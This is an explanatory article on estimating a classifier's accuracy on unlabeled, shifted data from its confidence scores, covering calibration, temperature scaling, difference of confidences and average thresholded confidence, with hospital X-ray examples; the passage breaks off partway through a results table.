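# Estimating a model's accuracy on unlabeled data from its confidence, and using the estimate to approve or withdraw models

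## How a model's confidence becomes an estimate of its accuracy

Suppose a hospital has developed a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, to read chest X-rays. Radiologists labeled several thousand images, and the classifier was right on 90% of those the developers held out of training. The developers now offer it to a second hospital, which has plenty of X-rays but no labels for them. Its scanners and patients differ from the first hospital's, so the classifier's accuracy there may not be 90%. Measuring it directly would mean paying radiologists to label a new set of images.

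Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use much the same case to explain why one would estimate accuracy without labels. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point to magnetic resonance imaging, where scanning protocols vary so much between sites that it is often unclear whether a model still works at a local hospital.

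*On the Efficacy of Generalization Error Prediction Scoring Functions* (Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan, 2023) defines a generalization error predictor as a procedure that takes a trained classifier and an unlabeled dataset, uses a score for each sample, and returns one number, the classifier's estimated error on that dataset. Error is the share of wrong predictions, so accuracy is one minus error. The labeled data from the first hospital are the source data, the unlabeled data from the second are the target data, and any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift.

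### The score

The raw material is already in the classifier's output. For an input and $k$ possible classes, a neural network computes $k$ real numbers $z_1, \dots, z_k$, the logits, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_j$. That largest value, called the maximum softmax probability, is the most common confidence score. A confidence score is a number that should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be correct. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives about 67%, 24% and 9%, so the confidence is 67%. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 leaves the prediction unchanged but raises the confidence to 87%. The exponential makes the score very sensitive to the scale of the logits, and whether the prediction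 is correct does not determine that scale for an unseen image.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's maximum softmax probability separates its correct predictions from its wrong ones. For each test set, they measured how often a randomly chosen correct prediction had a higher maximum softmax probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. They got 97% on handwritten digits, 93% on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) and 87% on CIFAR-100 (the same kind of photograph in a hundred classes). On text, they got 82% for the sentiment of film reviews and 96% for tagging parts of speech in newspaper articles. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still listed this score as a general-purpose baseline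 that was not trivial to beat.

In the same experiments, wrong predictions had a mean confidence of 80% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on the digits. On a dataset made up entirely of those CIFAR-10 mistakes, using mean confidence as the accuracy estimate would give 80%, when the true accuracy is zero. A digit classifier given random noise had a mean confidence of 91%. Confidence therefore ranks predictions well, but its values don't match accuracy. A good ranking is enough to pick out doubtful scans for a doctor to review, which is one use Hendrycks and Gimpel had in mind. Estimating accuracy also requires the values to be right, or some way to correct them.

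Negative entropy is a second score computed from the same softmax output. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, define it as

$$s = \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

Negative entropy equals zero when one class has all the probability and falls to $-\log k$ when all $k$ classes have equal probability. Unlike the maximum softmax probability, it depends on how the remaining probability is distributed among the other classes. For example, an output with 50% on each of two classes and an output with 50% on one class and 5% on each of ten others both have a maximum softmax probability of 50%, but their negative entropies are about −0.69 and −1.84. Because negative entropy is not a probability, converting its mean over a dataset into an accuracy requires a further rule.

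### From many scores to one estimate

Every generalization error predictor combines a scoring function, which gives one number per sample, with an aggregation rule, which turns thousands of these numbers into a single estimate. The rule can be a plain mean, the share of samples whose score passes some threshold, or a regression fitted to several other labeled datasets. Trivedi and colleagues object that published methods tend to differ in both parts at once, so readers may credit the score for an improvement that came from the rule. For example, a mediocre score with an elaborate regression fitted to extra labeled data may beat a good score with a plain mean. They therefore held one simple thresholding rule fixed and changed only the score. Li and colleagues treat correcting the scores as a separate step between scoring and aggregation. They also leave open which metric is estimated, since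 a clinic may care more about the share of sick patients the model finds than about its accuracy.

The simplest pairing joins the maximum softmax probability to the plain mean. This is average confidence:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \, p_j(x_i)$$

If a classifier labels four X-rays with confidences of 95%, 90%, 80% and 55%, its average confidence is 80%, so its estimated accuracy on such images is also 80%.

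Whether that is a good estimate depends on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if its predictions with confidence $p$ are correct a fraction $p$ of the time, for every value of $p$. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 one expects 80 to be right. Write $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence. Then

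$$\text{accuracy} = P(\hat Y = Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P)\big]$$

$$= \mathbb{E}[\hat P] = \text{expected average confidence}$$

The upper line groups the predictions by confidence and averages the groups' accuracies, which is valid for any classifier. The lower line replaces each group's accuracy with $\hat P$, because the two are equal when the model is calibrated. On a finite sample, the mean also has some random error, which statistical theory can quantify.

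Average confidence can match accuracy even when a model isn't calibrated, because overconfidence in some groups can cancel underconfidence in others. Calibration on the source data also doesn't guarantee a match elsewhere. A classifier that assigns 90% confidence to every prediction and is right on 90% of the source data is perfectly calibrated there. But its average confidence will be 90% at every hospital, including one where it is wrong half the time. A useful confidence score has to be at the right level and also fall when accuracy falls.

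Real networks' confidence often differs considerably from their accuracy. Guo and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of samples. Most of the image and text classifiers they trained had a calibration error of 4 to 10 percentage points. A 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 had a calibration error of 16.5 points, and its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the two nearly matched for an old five-layer design. Part of their explanation is that a large network can classify almost every training example correctly, then keep lowering its training loss by raising its confidence. They found that test error on CIFAR-100 fell from 29% to 27% while the predicted probabilities got worse.

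### Temperature scaling

The standard repair is temperature scaling. One divides all logits by a single positive number $T$, the temperature, before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together. With $T = 2$ the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 67% to 51%. The order of the classes does not change, so neither do the predictions or the accuracy. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, prove that among corrections that apply a linear map to the logits, this is the only one with that property. (The temperature setting of a chatbot is the same quantity, except that there a person usually picks it by hand to make the text more or less random.)

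The usual way to find $T$ is to choose the value that makes the true labels of held-out source data most probable under the rescaled model. Another option, more directly suited to estimating accuracy, is to choose the $T$ at which average confidence equals accuracy on those data. Either rule can be unreliable when the validation set is small. Mattei and Loureiro point out that if the classifier makes no mistakes on it, the usual rule gives a temperature of zero, which pushes every confidence to 100%. They suggest forbidding temperatures below 1, so that the correction can never make the model more confident.

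Temperature scaling is a small change, but it greatly reduced calibration error in the experiments of Guo and colleagues. The error fell from 16.5 points to 1.3 for the 110-layer network, and from 6.3 to 2.0 for a 161-layer network on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand classes. More flexible corrections mostly did no better. But Guo and colleagues drew their validation and test images from the same distribution, while the second hospital's images come from a different one. A classifier's calibration depends on the distribution of the data, and the temperature contains no information about the target data.

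*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) measured how well calibration holds up when the test data shifts. It took networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and distorted the test images in 80 ways, using 16 types of corruption, such as blur, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error low under mild distortion, but the error rose as the distortion grew. On CIFAR-10, the median error over the corrupted sets was 4.9 points, and a quarter of the sets had errors of 18 points or more. Without temperature scaling, those figures were 12.7 and 28.8. An ensemble, which averaged the outputs of ten independently trained networks, did better than either, at 3.7 and 11.0. In a test on advertising clicks, where the data was shifted by scrambling category codes, temperature scaling made calibration slightly worse.

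On any one dataset, the gap between average confidence and accuracy can never exceed the expected calibration error, because the gap is the same weighted sum with the signs kept. The two are equal if the classifier is overconfident in every bin. Average confidence was therefore off by at most 4.9 points on half of those corrupted sets, but it could have been off by 18 points or more on the worst quarter.

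Tests on blurred photographs may not show how well a model will be calibrated at a new hospital. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new mammography scanners, new staining protocols for tissue slides and new patient populations for chest X-rays. The results were somewhat more encouraging than earlier ones. Classifiers that started from a foundation model, a large network already trained on a broad collection of images, were clearly better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch, and ensembles again helped. More surprisingly, single models were better calibrated under shift when the data for fitting the temperature included some unrelated pictures of textures, about a tenth as many as the validation images. This often worsened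 calibration on the source data, though, so the best-calibrated model at one hospital may not be the best calibrated at another. For ensembles, adding the textures frequently worsened calibration under shift as well.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Two idealized kinds of shift help explain how calibration goes wrong. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label given an input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, suppose a clinic that predicts strokes from age and blood pressure opens a branch in a town with many retired people. The branch sees more 75-year-olds, but a 75-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk of stroke in both places.

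A model calibrated on source data can lose its calibration when the mix of patients changes. It would stay calibrated if its probabilities were correct for every patient, but calibration only requires them to be correct on average among predictions with the same confidence. Suppose half of the predictions with 80% confidence are for patients under 60 and are right 90% of the time, and the other half are for older patients and are right 70% of the time. Together they are right 80% of the time, so the model is calibrated at that level. In the new town nearly all patients are older, so predictions with 80% confidence are right only about 70% of the time.

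Under label shift the mix of labels changes while the distribution of inputs given each label, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) gives the example of an outbreak, in which more people have the disease but it produces the same symptoms as before. The assumption suits problems in which the label causes the input, and *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives diagnosis and object recognition as examples.

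Label shift makes a model's confidence inaccurate by changing the base rate. Suppose 10% of patients had the disease when the developers calibrated the model, and for a certain set of symptoms it gives a 30% chance of disease, so it predicts "healthy" with 70% confidence. If an outbreak raises the prevalence to 25%, the odds of disease triple for anyone with those symptoms, and the true chance rises to 56%. The model still predicts "healthy" with 70% confidence, but it is right only 44% of the time for these patients.

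Real shifts are rarely of only one kind. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanner, the patients and the share of sick people changed together.

### How researchers test an estimator

To find out whether an estimator works, researchers need target data for which they do know the answers. They collect many labeled datasets that differ from the source data, hide the labels from the estimator, let it produce an accuracy estimate for each dataset, and only then use the labels to compute the true accuracy. Garg and colleagues worked this way with photographs, satellite images, product reviews and several other kinds of data. The usual summary is the mean absolute error over the $m$ test sets:

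$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{t=1}^{m} \left| \widehat{\text{acc}}_t - \text{acc}_t \right|$$

Estimates of 90%, 80% and 70% against true accuracies of 85%, 78% and 60% are off by 5, 2 and 10 points, so the mean absolute error is 5.7 points.

Garg and colleagues tested average confidence as an estimate of accuracy for ImageNet classifiers facing natural shifts, such as newly collected photographs. The mean absolute error was 18.1 points, and temperature scaling on source data reduced it to 6.0. Temperature scaling is therefore well worth doing, even though its guarantee does not extend to the target data. In a harder test, the classes stayed the same but the target images showed subtypes of living things that were missing from the training data. Scaling reduced the error there from 35.7 to 26.1 points, which is still too large for the estimate to be of much use.

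The average also counts an estimate that is 10 points too high the same as one that is 10 points too low, although only the first can lead a hospital to use a bad model on patients. It can hide rare, large errors too. An estimator that misses by 2 points on nine test sets and by 30 on the tenth has a mean absolute error of 4.8 points, the same as one that misses by 4.8 every time. The second hospital has only one dataset, and the estimate for it could be the one that is off by 30 points.

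### Approval and withdrawal

The tolerable error in the estimate depends on the decision. Before deployment, the second hospital is deciding whether to approve the model. It gathers a batch of its own X-rays, computes the estimate once and compares it with the model's accuracy at the first hospital. It sets a margin, the largest drop in accuracy it will accept, at perhaps five percentage points. If the estimated drop is close to the margin, the hospital still has time to pay for a few hundred labels, because no patient depends on the model yet.

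After deployment, staff decide whether to withdraw the model. Every week or month, they repeat the estimate on the images that have come in and compare it with a tolerance, the lowest accuracy at which the model may stay in use. Trivedi and colleagues mean this kind of decision when they write of temporarily pulling a model from production. The batches are smaller than before deployment, and each new estimate is another chance for a false alarm, but some true labels may arrive as biopsies and follow-up visits settle the diagnoses. The harm from a biased estimate also changes. An estimate that is five points too high every month at the second hospital can get a bad model approved, but it can still reveal that the model has become worse since its first month there, because the constant excess cancels when one month's estimate is subtracted from another's.

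## Difference of confidences, tested on ImageNet classifiers

Subtracting one month's estimate from another's removes a constant error, and the same subtraction works between two hospitals. If a classifier's average confidence is four points above its accuracy on labeled data from the first hospital, one can estimate its accuracy at the second by subtracting four points from its average confidence there. Guillory and colleagues proposed this correction, called difference of confidences, and tested it on classifiers trained on ImageNet. They compared it with methods that measure how far the new images lie from the old ones instead of using confidence.

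### Regression on a distance between datasets

Deng and Zheng (2021), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, called the task automatic model evaluation and treated it as a regression in which every data point is a whole dataset. The input is a numerical description of the dataset, and the output is the classifier's accuracy on it. Fitting such a regression takes many labeled datasets that share the same classes but differ in distribution. Very few exist, so Deng and Zheng made their own. They cut objects of 12 kinds out of labeled photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and applied three alterations chosen at random from six, such as rotation or a change of brightness. Each new dataset kept the labels of the original photographs. They made 1,600 datasets and fitted the regression on 1,000.

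Their simplest description of a dataset is a single number, the Fréchet distance from the training data. A neural network turns each image into a vector of features just before it computes the logits. Let $\mu_S$ and $\Sigma_S$ be the mean and covariance matrix of these vectors on the source data, and $\mu_T$ and $\Sigma_T$ the same on the target data. Then

$$\text{FD} = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\big)$$

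The first term measures how far the average image has moved, and the second measures how much the spread around it has changed. On the manufactured datasets, the distance had a rank correlation of about −0.91 with accuracy. Rank correlation compares two orderings and runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. A straight line fitted to the distances and accuracies of these datasets then converts the distance of any new dataset into an accuracy estimate.

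On real photographs, the line did reasonably well for two collections, estimating accuracies of 84% and 83% when the true values were 86% and 89%. For a third, Caltech, it estimated 80% when the true accuracy was 93%. Caltech's images show a prominent object on a plain background, which makes them very different from the training photographs but also easy to classify. The Fréchet distance measures how much the images differ, but not whether the difference makes them harder. A small neural network that also received the means and covariances did better, estimating 89% for Caltech. Deng and Zheng still warn that their method assumes the manufactured alterations resemble those in the real world. It would still return an estimate for a dataset of ambiguous or adversarial images, but the estimate would be wrong.

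### Subtracting the overconfidence

Confidence has an advantage over distance here, because it at least tries to track whether an image is hard. Write $\text{AC}_S$ and $\text{AC}_T$ for average confidence on the source and target data. The difference of confidences is

$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T$$

and the direct way to use it is to assume that accuracy falls by the same amount:

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T = \text{acc}_S - \text{DoC}$$

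Say a classifier has 76% accuracy and 80% average confidence on the source data, and 70% average confidence on the target data. Its confidence has fallen by 10 points, so its estimated accuracy on the target data is 66%.

To see when this is right, let $o = \text{AC} - \text{acc}$ be the classifier's overconfidence on a dataset. Substituting it into the estimate gives

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T - \text{acc}_T = o_T - o_S$$

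The error of plain average confidence is $o_T$. Subtracting the source overconfidence removes all of this error only if the classifier is exactly as overconfident on the target data as on the source data. In the example, the source overconfidence is four points. If the true target accuracy is 66%, the target overconfidence is also four points and the estimate is exact. If the true accuracy is 55%, the target overconfidence is 15 points and the estimate is 11 points too high. The correction can also make the estimate worse. If the true accuracy is 69%, average confidence is one point too high, but the corrected estimate is three points too low.

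The two overconfidences need not be equal, and there is some reason to expect the second to be larger. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration error rises as images become more distorted. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes the same tendency in radar classifiers, which may give high confidence to wrong classes once the echoes stop resembling the training data. The direct estimate is therefore likely to be too high more often than too low.

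Li and colleagues, whose work on magnetic resonance imaging came up earlier, write the correction as one constant subtracted from every confidence (they also propose a separate constant for each predicted class). Temperature scaling instead lowers different confidences by different amounts. With two classes and a temperature of 1.5, a confidence of 99.9% falls by about one point and a confidence of 80% by eight. If a shift turns many near-certain predictions into doubtful ones, the temperature correction grows and the constant does not. This may be part of why temperature scaling did better in their tests on small photographs and skin lesions, with a mean absolute error of 7.3 points against 10.4. Subtracting the constant after temperature scaling changes nothing if the temperature was chosen to make average confidence equal accuracy on the source data, because $o_S$ is then zero and the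 direct estimate equals average confidence.

Guillory and colleagues therefore also used the difference in a second way, as the input to a regression. For each classifier, they took a set of labeled, shifted datasets and fitted a line to the true drops in accuracy:

$$\text{acc}_S - \text{acc}_T \approx w_0 + w_1 \cdot \text{DoC}$$

Suppose that on those datasets accuracy falls by 15 points for every 10-point fall in confidence. The line then has a slope of 1.5, so if confidence falls by 8 points on a new dataset, the estimated drop in accuracy is 12 points. The true drop always equals $\text{DoC} + (o_T - o_S)$, so fitting the line estimates how fast overconfidence grows as confidence falls, whereas the direct form assumes that it doesn't grow.

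They also tried a difference of entropies, which subtracts the mean entropy on the target data from the mean entropy on the source data. Entropy here is the negative entropy score with its sign reversed. The result isn't in units of accuracy, so this version always needs a regression.

### Twelve networks and six natural shifts

The experiment used 12 networks trained on ImageNet. They included AlexNet, an early and fairly small design, five sizes of ResNet, and three networks whose training included artificially altered images. Guillory and colleagues fitted the regressions on synthetic corruptions of ImageNet photographs: noise, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital damage such as heavy compression. Synthetic corruptions are practical because anyone with labeled source images can make them without paying for new labels.

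The main test was on six natural shifts, which came from how people collected the images. Three were versions of ImageNet-V2, an attempt to repeat the original collection of ImageNet. The fourth consisted of video frames, the fifth of sketches, and the sixth (ImageNet-Rendition) of images such as art, cartoons and toys. Some of these contain only 200 or 30 of ImageNet's thousand classes. For those, the researchers recomputed source accuracy and confidence on the shared classes alone, so that a change in the classes would not be mistaken for a change in the images. They kept similar shifts in the same group so that no regression was tested on a shift similar to one it was fitted on.

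Using each network's ImageNet accuracy as the estimate, which assumes no drop, gave a mean absolute error of 23 points. Average confidence reduced that to 9.2 points. The direct form of difference of confidences had an error of 7.2 points, the regression on difference of entropies 7.5, and the regression on difference of confidences 5.0. Entropy did worse than confidence in the same kind of regression, which is a little surprising because entropy uses the whole softmax output and confidence uses only the largest value.

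Nearly all the confidence-based estimates were too high, so the two points that the direct form removed (from 9.2 to 7.2) are roughly the networks' average overconfidence on ImageNet itself. The remaining seven points appeared only under the shift, and the regression could remove some of them only because it was fitted on other shifts.

None of the distance methods did as well as average confidence. A regression on Fréchet distance had an error of 11.3 points. Another method, which trained a second classifier to tell source images from target images and used its success as the distance, had an error of over 20 points. Yet on a held-out group of synthetic corruptions, Fréchet distance and difference of confidences both had errors of about 3.9 points, and most of the other distances were close behind. Tests on synthetic corruptions alone would therefore have given no reason to choose difference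 of confidences over Fréchet distance.

Temperature scaling did not beat plain average confidence in this experiment, although Garg and colleagues later found that it helped a great deal on natural shifts of ImageNet. Their networks started from an error about twice as large as here, so they were probably more overconfident on the source data, which gave temperature scaling more to correct. Guillory and colleagues also compared a single 101-layer ResNet with an ensemble of five ResNets. Difference of confidences gave better estimates for the single network than average confidence gave for the ensemble, with a fraction of the computation. It also improved the ensemble's estimates.

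An average error of 5.0 points is an improvement, but it is as large as the second hospital's margin. An estimated drop of three points could easily be a true drop of eight, especially since the estimates tend to be optimistic. The average also covers very different datasets. On the video frames and the easiest version of ImageNet-V2, uncorrected average confidence was within five points of the true accuracy. On sketches and renditions, the regression's error was still larger than the error of uncorrected average confidence on any of the other four datasets.

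Later tests have been less favorable to the direct form. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other estimators on 18 groups of shifted image datasets. Its mean absolute error was 12.7 points, slightly worse than the 12.3 for average confidence, while a method based on a confidence threshold had an error of 8.5. The direct form differs from average confidence only by subtracting the classifier's overconfidence on the source data, so near-equal errors would be expected if the classifiers had almost no overconfidence there. The subtraction would then change the estimate very little, however overconfident the classifiers became on the shifted data.

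A hospital might also want to choose among several models, which is a different task from estimating the accuracy of one. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used difference of confidences to rank 109 ImageNet models by their accuracy on shifted data. The rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.96 on ImageNet-V2 but 0.34 on the renditions. On the video frames it was −0.69, so the score tended to rank the worse models higher. The test is partly unfair because the score leaves out each model's source accuracy, and a model can lose more accuracy than its rivals and still be more accurate than they are. Still, the model whose confidence fell least can't be assumed to be the most accurate.

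### ImageNet-A

The worst result came from ImageNet-A, which Guillory and colleagues kept apart from the six natural shifts. The networks lost an average of 87 points of accuracy on it. The regression on difference of confidences missed the true accuracy by 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence and 71 for the regression on Fréchet distance.

To build this dataset, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019, *Natural Adversarial Examples*) downloaded large numbers of photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran them through two versions of a 50-layer ResNet. They deleted every image that either network classified correctly or for which either gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. Then they picked out unambiguous pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the networks' filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, of which 80 were kept. The final 7,500 images are unaltered photographs,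 and the researchers estimate that people classify about 90% of them correctly. Networks not used in the selection also fail on them. One classified about 2% correctly, while ordinary classifiers get 90% or more right on normal ImageNet photographs of the same classes.

Confidence is a poor guide here because of how the filter selects images. Among ordinary photographs that a calibrated network labels with 80% confidence, four in five predictions are right. The filter removes the photographs the network gets right and keeps those it gets wrong. It limits the network's confidence in the correct class but not in the wrong class it predicts, so accuracy collapses while confidence falls only part of the way. With accuracy near zero, an error of 47.6 points implies that average confidence was still around 50%. The direct form, which subtracts the source overconfidence, was still off by 47.4 points.

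Hospitals don't select X-rays by checking which ones a classifier gets wrong, so I would not expect an error anywhere near 39 points from a new scanner. But milder selection of this kind seems plausible. If a clinic uses one program for the easy scans and passes only the scans it handles poorly to a second model with similar weaknesses, the second model will misclassify a larger share of them than it would of all the clinic's scans.

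### What the fitted line assumes

A regression fitted on noise and fog gives good estimates for sketches only if, as confidence falls, overconfidence grows at about the same rate for both kinds of shift. Guillory and colleagues tested this by fitting the regression on different groups of shifts. The second synthetic group consisted of four kinds of blur, speckle noise, spatter, changed color saturation and a further Gaussian blur. All figures are mean absolute errors in points.

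| Method and data used for fitting | Noise, weather, digital | Blur and others | Six natural shifts | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, no fitting | 9.2 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 47.6 |
| Direct difference, no fitting | 5.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 | 47.4 |
| Regression on noise, weather, digital | – | 3.9 | 5.0 | 38.9 |
| Regression on blur and others | 3.2 | – | 6.6 | 43.2 |
| Regression on the six natural shifts | 7.0 | 9.6 | – | 29.3 |

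Fitting on one synthetic group worked very well for the other. The choice of corruptions mattered more for natural shifts, where fitting on blur instead of noise and weather raised the error from 5.0 to 6.6 points. Fitting on natural shifts reduced the error on ImageNet-A from 38.9 to 29.3 points, which is still useless for a decision. The same regression did worse on both synthetic groups than the direct form, which involves no fitting, and on the blur group it did worse even than plain average confidence. Presumably overconfidence grows faster under natural shifts, so a line fitted to them predicts too large a drop in accuracy on blurred images.

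In the blur group, the regression fitted on noise, weather and digital damage gave better estimates than average confidence for six of the eight corruptions and worse estimates for the other two, defocus blur and Gaussian blur. Guillory and colleagues did not explain this. It would happen if those two blurs lowered the networks' confidence without making the networks much more overconfident, because the regression would then add an unnecessary correction.

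How well the regression works also depends on how the model was trained. On natural shifts, the regression improved the estimates for 11 of the 12 networks. The exception had trained with both AugMix and DeepAugment, two techniques that alter training images to make a network more robust. This network lost 20 points of accuracy on synthetic corruptions and 20 on natural shifts, while a standard 50-layer ResNet lost 37 and 25. Its training had made corrupted photographs fairly familiar, so its behavior on them was a poor guide to its behavior on sketches. Many developers now routinely train on altered images. If the second hospital wants to fit a regression on corrupted X-rays, it has to find out which alterations the developers used in training and fit on different ones.

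## Average thresholded confidence

Fitting a regression to the difference of confidences requires several labeled, shifted datasets. Garg and colleagues designed average thresholded confidence to need labels only for source data. Despite its name, the method counts the confidences above a threshold instead of averaging them.

### The algorithm

The method accepts any confidence score. Garg and colleagues tried the maximum softmax probability and negative entropy. There are three steps:

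1. Run the classifier on labeled source data that the developers held out of training. Compute the score of every sample and the classifier's accuracy.
2. Choose a threshold $t$ so that the share of these samples with a score above $t$ equals the accuracy.
3. Run the classifier on the target data. The share of target samples with a score above the same $t$ is the estimated accuracy.

Write $s(x)$ for the score of input $x$, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Steps 2 and 3 are then

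$$\frac{1}{n_S} \sum_{i=1}^{n_S} \mathbb{1}[s(x_i) > t] = \text{acc}_S$$

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T = \frac{1}{n_T} \sum_{j=1}^{n_T} \mathbb{1}[s(x_j) > t]$$

where the first sum runs over source samples and the second over target samples.

For example, ten labeled source images might have confidences of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.55. The classifier is right on eight of them, so the threshold must have eight confidences above it and two below. Any value between 0.60 and 0.70 works, and this example uses the midpoint, 0.65. Ten unlabeled target images have confidences of 0.98, 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.63, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.45. Six of these exceed 0.65, so the estimated accuracy on the target images is 60%.

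The two earlier methods give higher estimates. Average confidence on the target images is 71.8%. On the source images it is 82.3%, which is 2.3 points above the accuracy. Subtracting those 2.3 points from 71.8% gives the difference-of-confidences estimate, 69.5%. Average confidence fell by 10.5 points between the two sets, while the share of images above the threshold fell by 20. If the hospital's tolerance were 70%, it would keep the model in use based on average confidence but withdraw it based on either of the other two estimates. The example has no target labels, so we can't tell which estimate is closest to the true accuracy.

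It does show that a small validation set leaves the threshold loosely determined. A threshold of 0.62 fits the source images just as well and gives an estimate of 70%, and 0.69 gives 50%. With thousands of validation images the gaps between neighboring scores are tiny, but the threshold still has some random error. Garg and colleagues prove that if there is no shift at all, the estimate is within

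$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true accuracy with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $n$ is the number of validation samples. For 5,000 samples and a probability of 95%, this is 4.2 points, and for 1,000 samples it is 9.4. Bounds of this kind are cautious, and the usual error is much smaller. Still, a hospital with a margin of five points shouldn't set the threshold on a few hundred images.

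### Matching a total

Step 2 requires only that the number of source predictions above the threshold match the number that are correct, so the threshold need not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose the two wrong source predictions had confidences of 0.92 and 0.60. One wrong prediction is then above the threshold, and one correct prediction, at 0.55, is below it. These two errors cancel, so the count above the threshold is still eight, the number of correct predictions.

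The same bookkeeping gives the error of the estimate. The share of samples above the threshold consists of right and wrong predictions above it, while accuracy consists of right predictions above and below it. Subtracting one from the other leaves

$$\widehat{\text{acc}}_T - \text{acc}_T = P_T(\text{wrong},\, s > t) - P_T(\text{right},\, s \le t)$$

The choice of $t$ makes the two terms on the right equal on the source data. The estimate is exact on the target data if the terms are still equal there, however large they are. Suppose that, above the threshold, the classifier is wrong on the target images with confidences of 0.88, 0.81 and 0.66, and that below it the classifier is right only on the image at 0.58. Its accuracy is 40%, and the estimate of 60% is 20 points too high, because three wrong predictions are above the threshold and only one right prediction is below it.

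Step 2 only has to match the total, so it can find a threshold even for a useless score. Suppose source accuracy is 80% and the score is a random number. Some threshold will still have 80% of source samples above it, but about 80% of the samples in any other dataset will be above it too, so the estimate will always be about 80%. Like average confidence, the method needs a score that falls when accuracy falls.

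The method depends much less on the level of the score. Squaring every confidence in the example would move the threshold from 0.65 to about 0.42 but leave the estimate at 60%, because squaring keeps the images in the same order. Average confidence would change a lot. Even severe overconfidence therefore does not affect the estimate if the network is overconfident in the same way everywhere.

The method ignores how far a score is from the threshold. If ten new images all had a confidence of 70%, the estimate would be 100%, even though the classifier was right on only 80% of the source images and its confidence on most of them was higher. Real datasets are rarely this uniform, but the method would miss a shift that lowers confidence on many images from near certainty to just above the threshold. Garg and colleagues prove that no estimator can work for every kind of shift, and that theirs works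 in a simple model with two input features.

Temperature scaling matters only if it changes the order of the samples. With two classes it never does, and negative entropy gives the same order as the maximum softmax probability. With more classes, the order can change. Suppose a classifier with eleven classes is given two images. For the first, the second-highest logit is 1 below the top logit and the other nine are 10 below. For the second, the other ten logits are all 4 below the top one. The confidences are 73% and 85%, so the second image ranks higher. At a temperature of 2 they become 60% and 42%, and the first image ranks higher.

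### The first tests

Garg and colleagues tested the method on 20 combinations of a dataset and a kind of shift. For ImageNet, the natural shifts were the three versions of ImageNet-V2 and the sketches, and the synthetic shifts were 95 corrupted copies of the validation photographs (19 corruptions at five strengths). Four datasets came from WILDS, a collection of shifts that arise in practice. A classifier trained on older satellite images was tested on images from later years and from particular continents, and one that identified genetic treatments from microscope images of cells was tested on new laboratory batches. A classifier that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews was tested on reviews by new reviewers, and one that detected toxic comments was tested on comments mentioning particular groups, such as Muslims or women. Most of the image classifiers were 121-layer DenseNets, and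 the text classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a small language model. The researchers repeated each experiment with four random seeds.

The remaining shifts came from BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks built from ImageNet. BREEDS merges ImageNet's classes into broader ones and treats the original classes as subtypes. A classifier might learn the class "dog" from some breeds and then be tested on new photographs of those breeds or on photographs of breeds that were not in its training data. The number in each benchmark's name is its number of broad classes.

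The table gives mean absolute errors in points for part of these tests. In each cell, the first figure is without temperature scaling and the second is with it. (The paper prints formulas for the two baselines that mix up error and accuracy. The forms in the earlier sections, which estimate accuracy, are the correct ones.)

| Target data | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Threshold on maximum softmax | Threshold on negative entropy |
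|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural | 18.1 / 6.0 | 8.1 / 5.8 | 3.9 / 2.2 | 2.1 / 0.8 |
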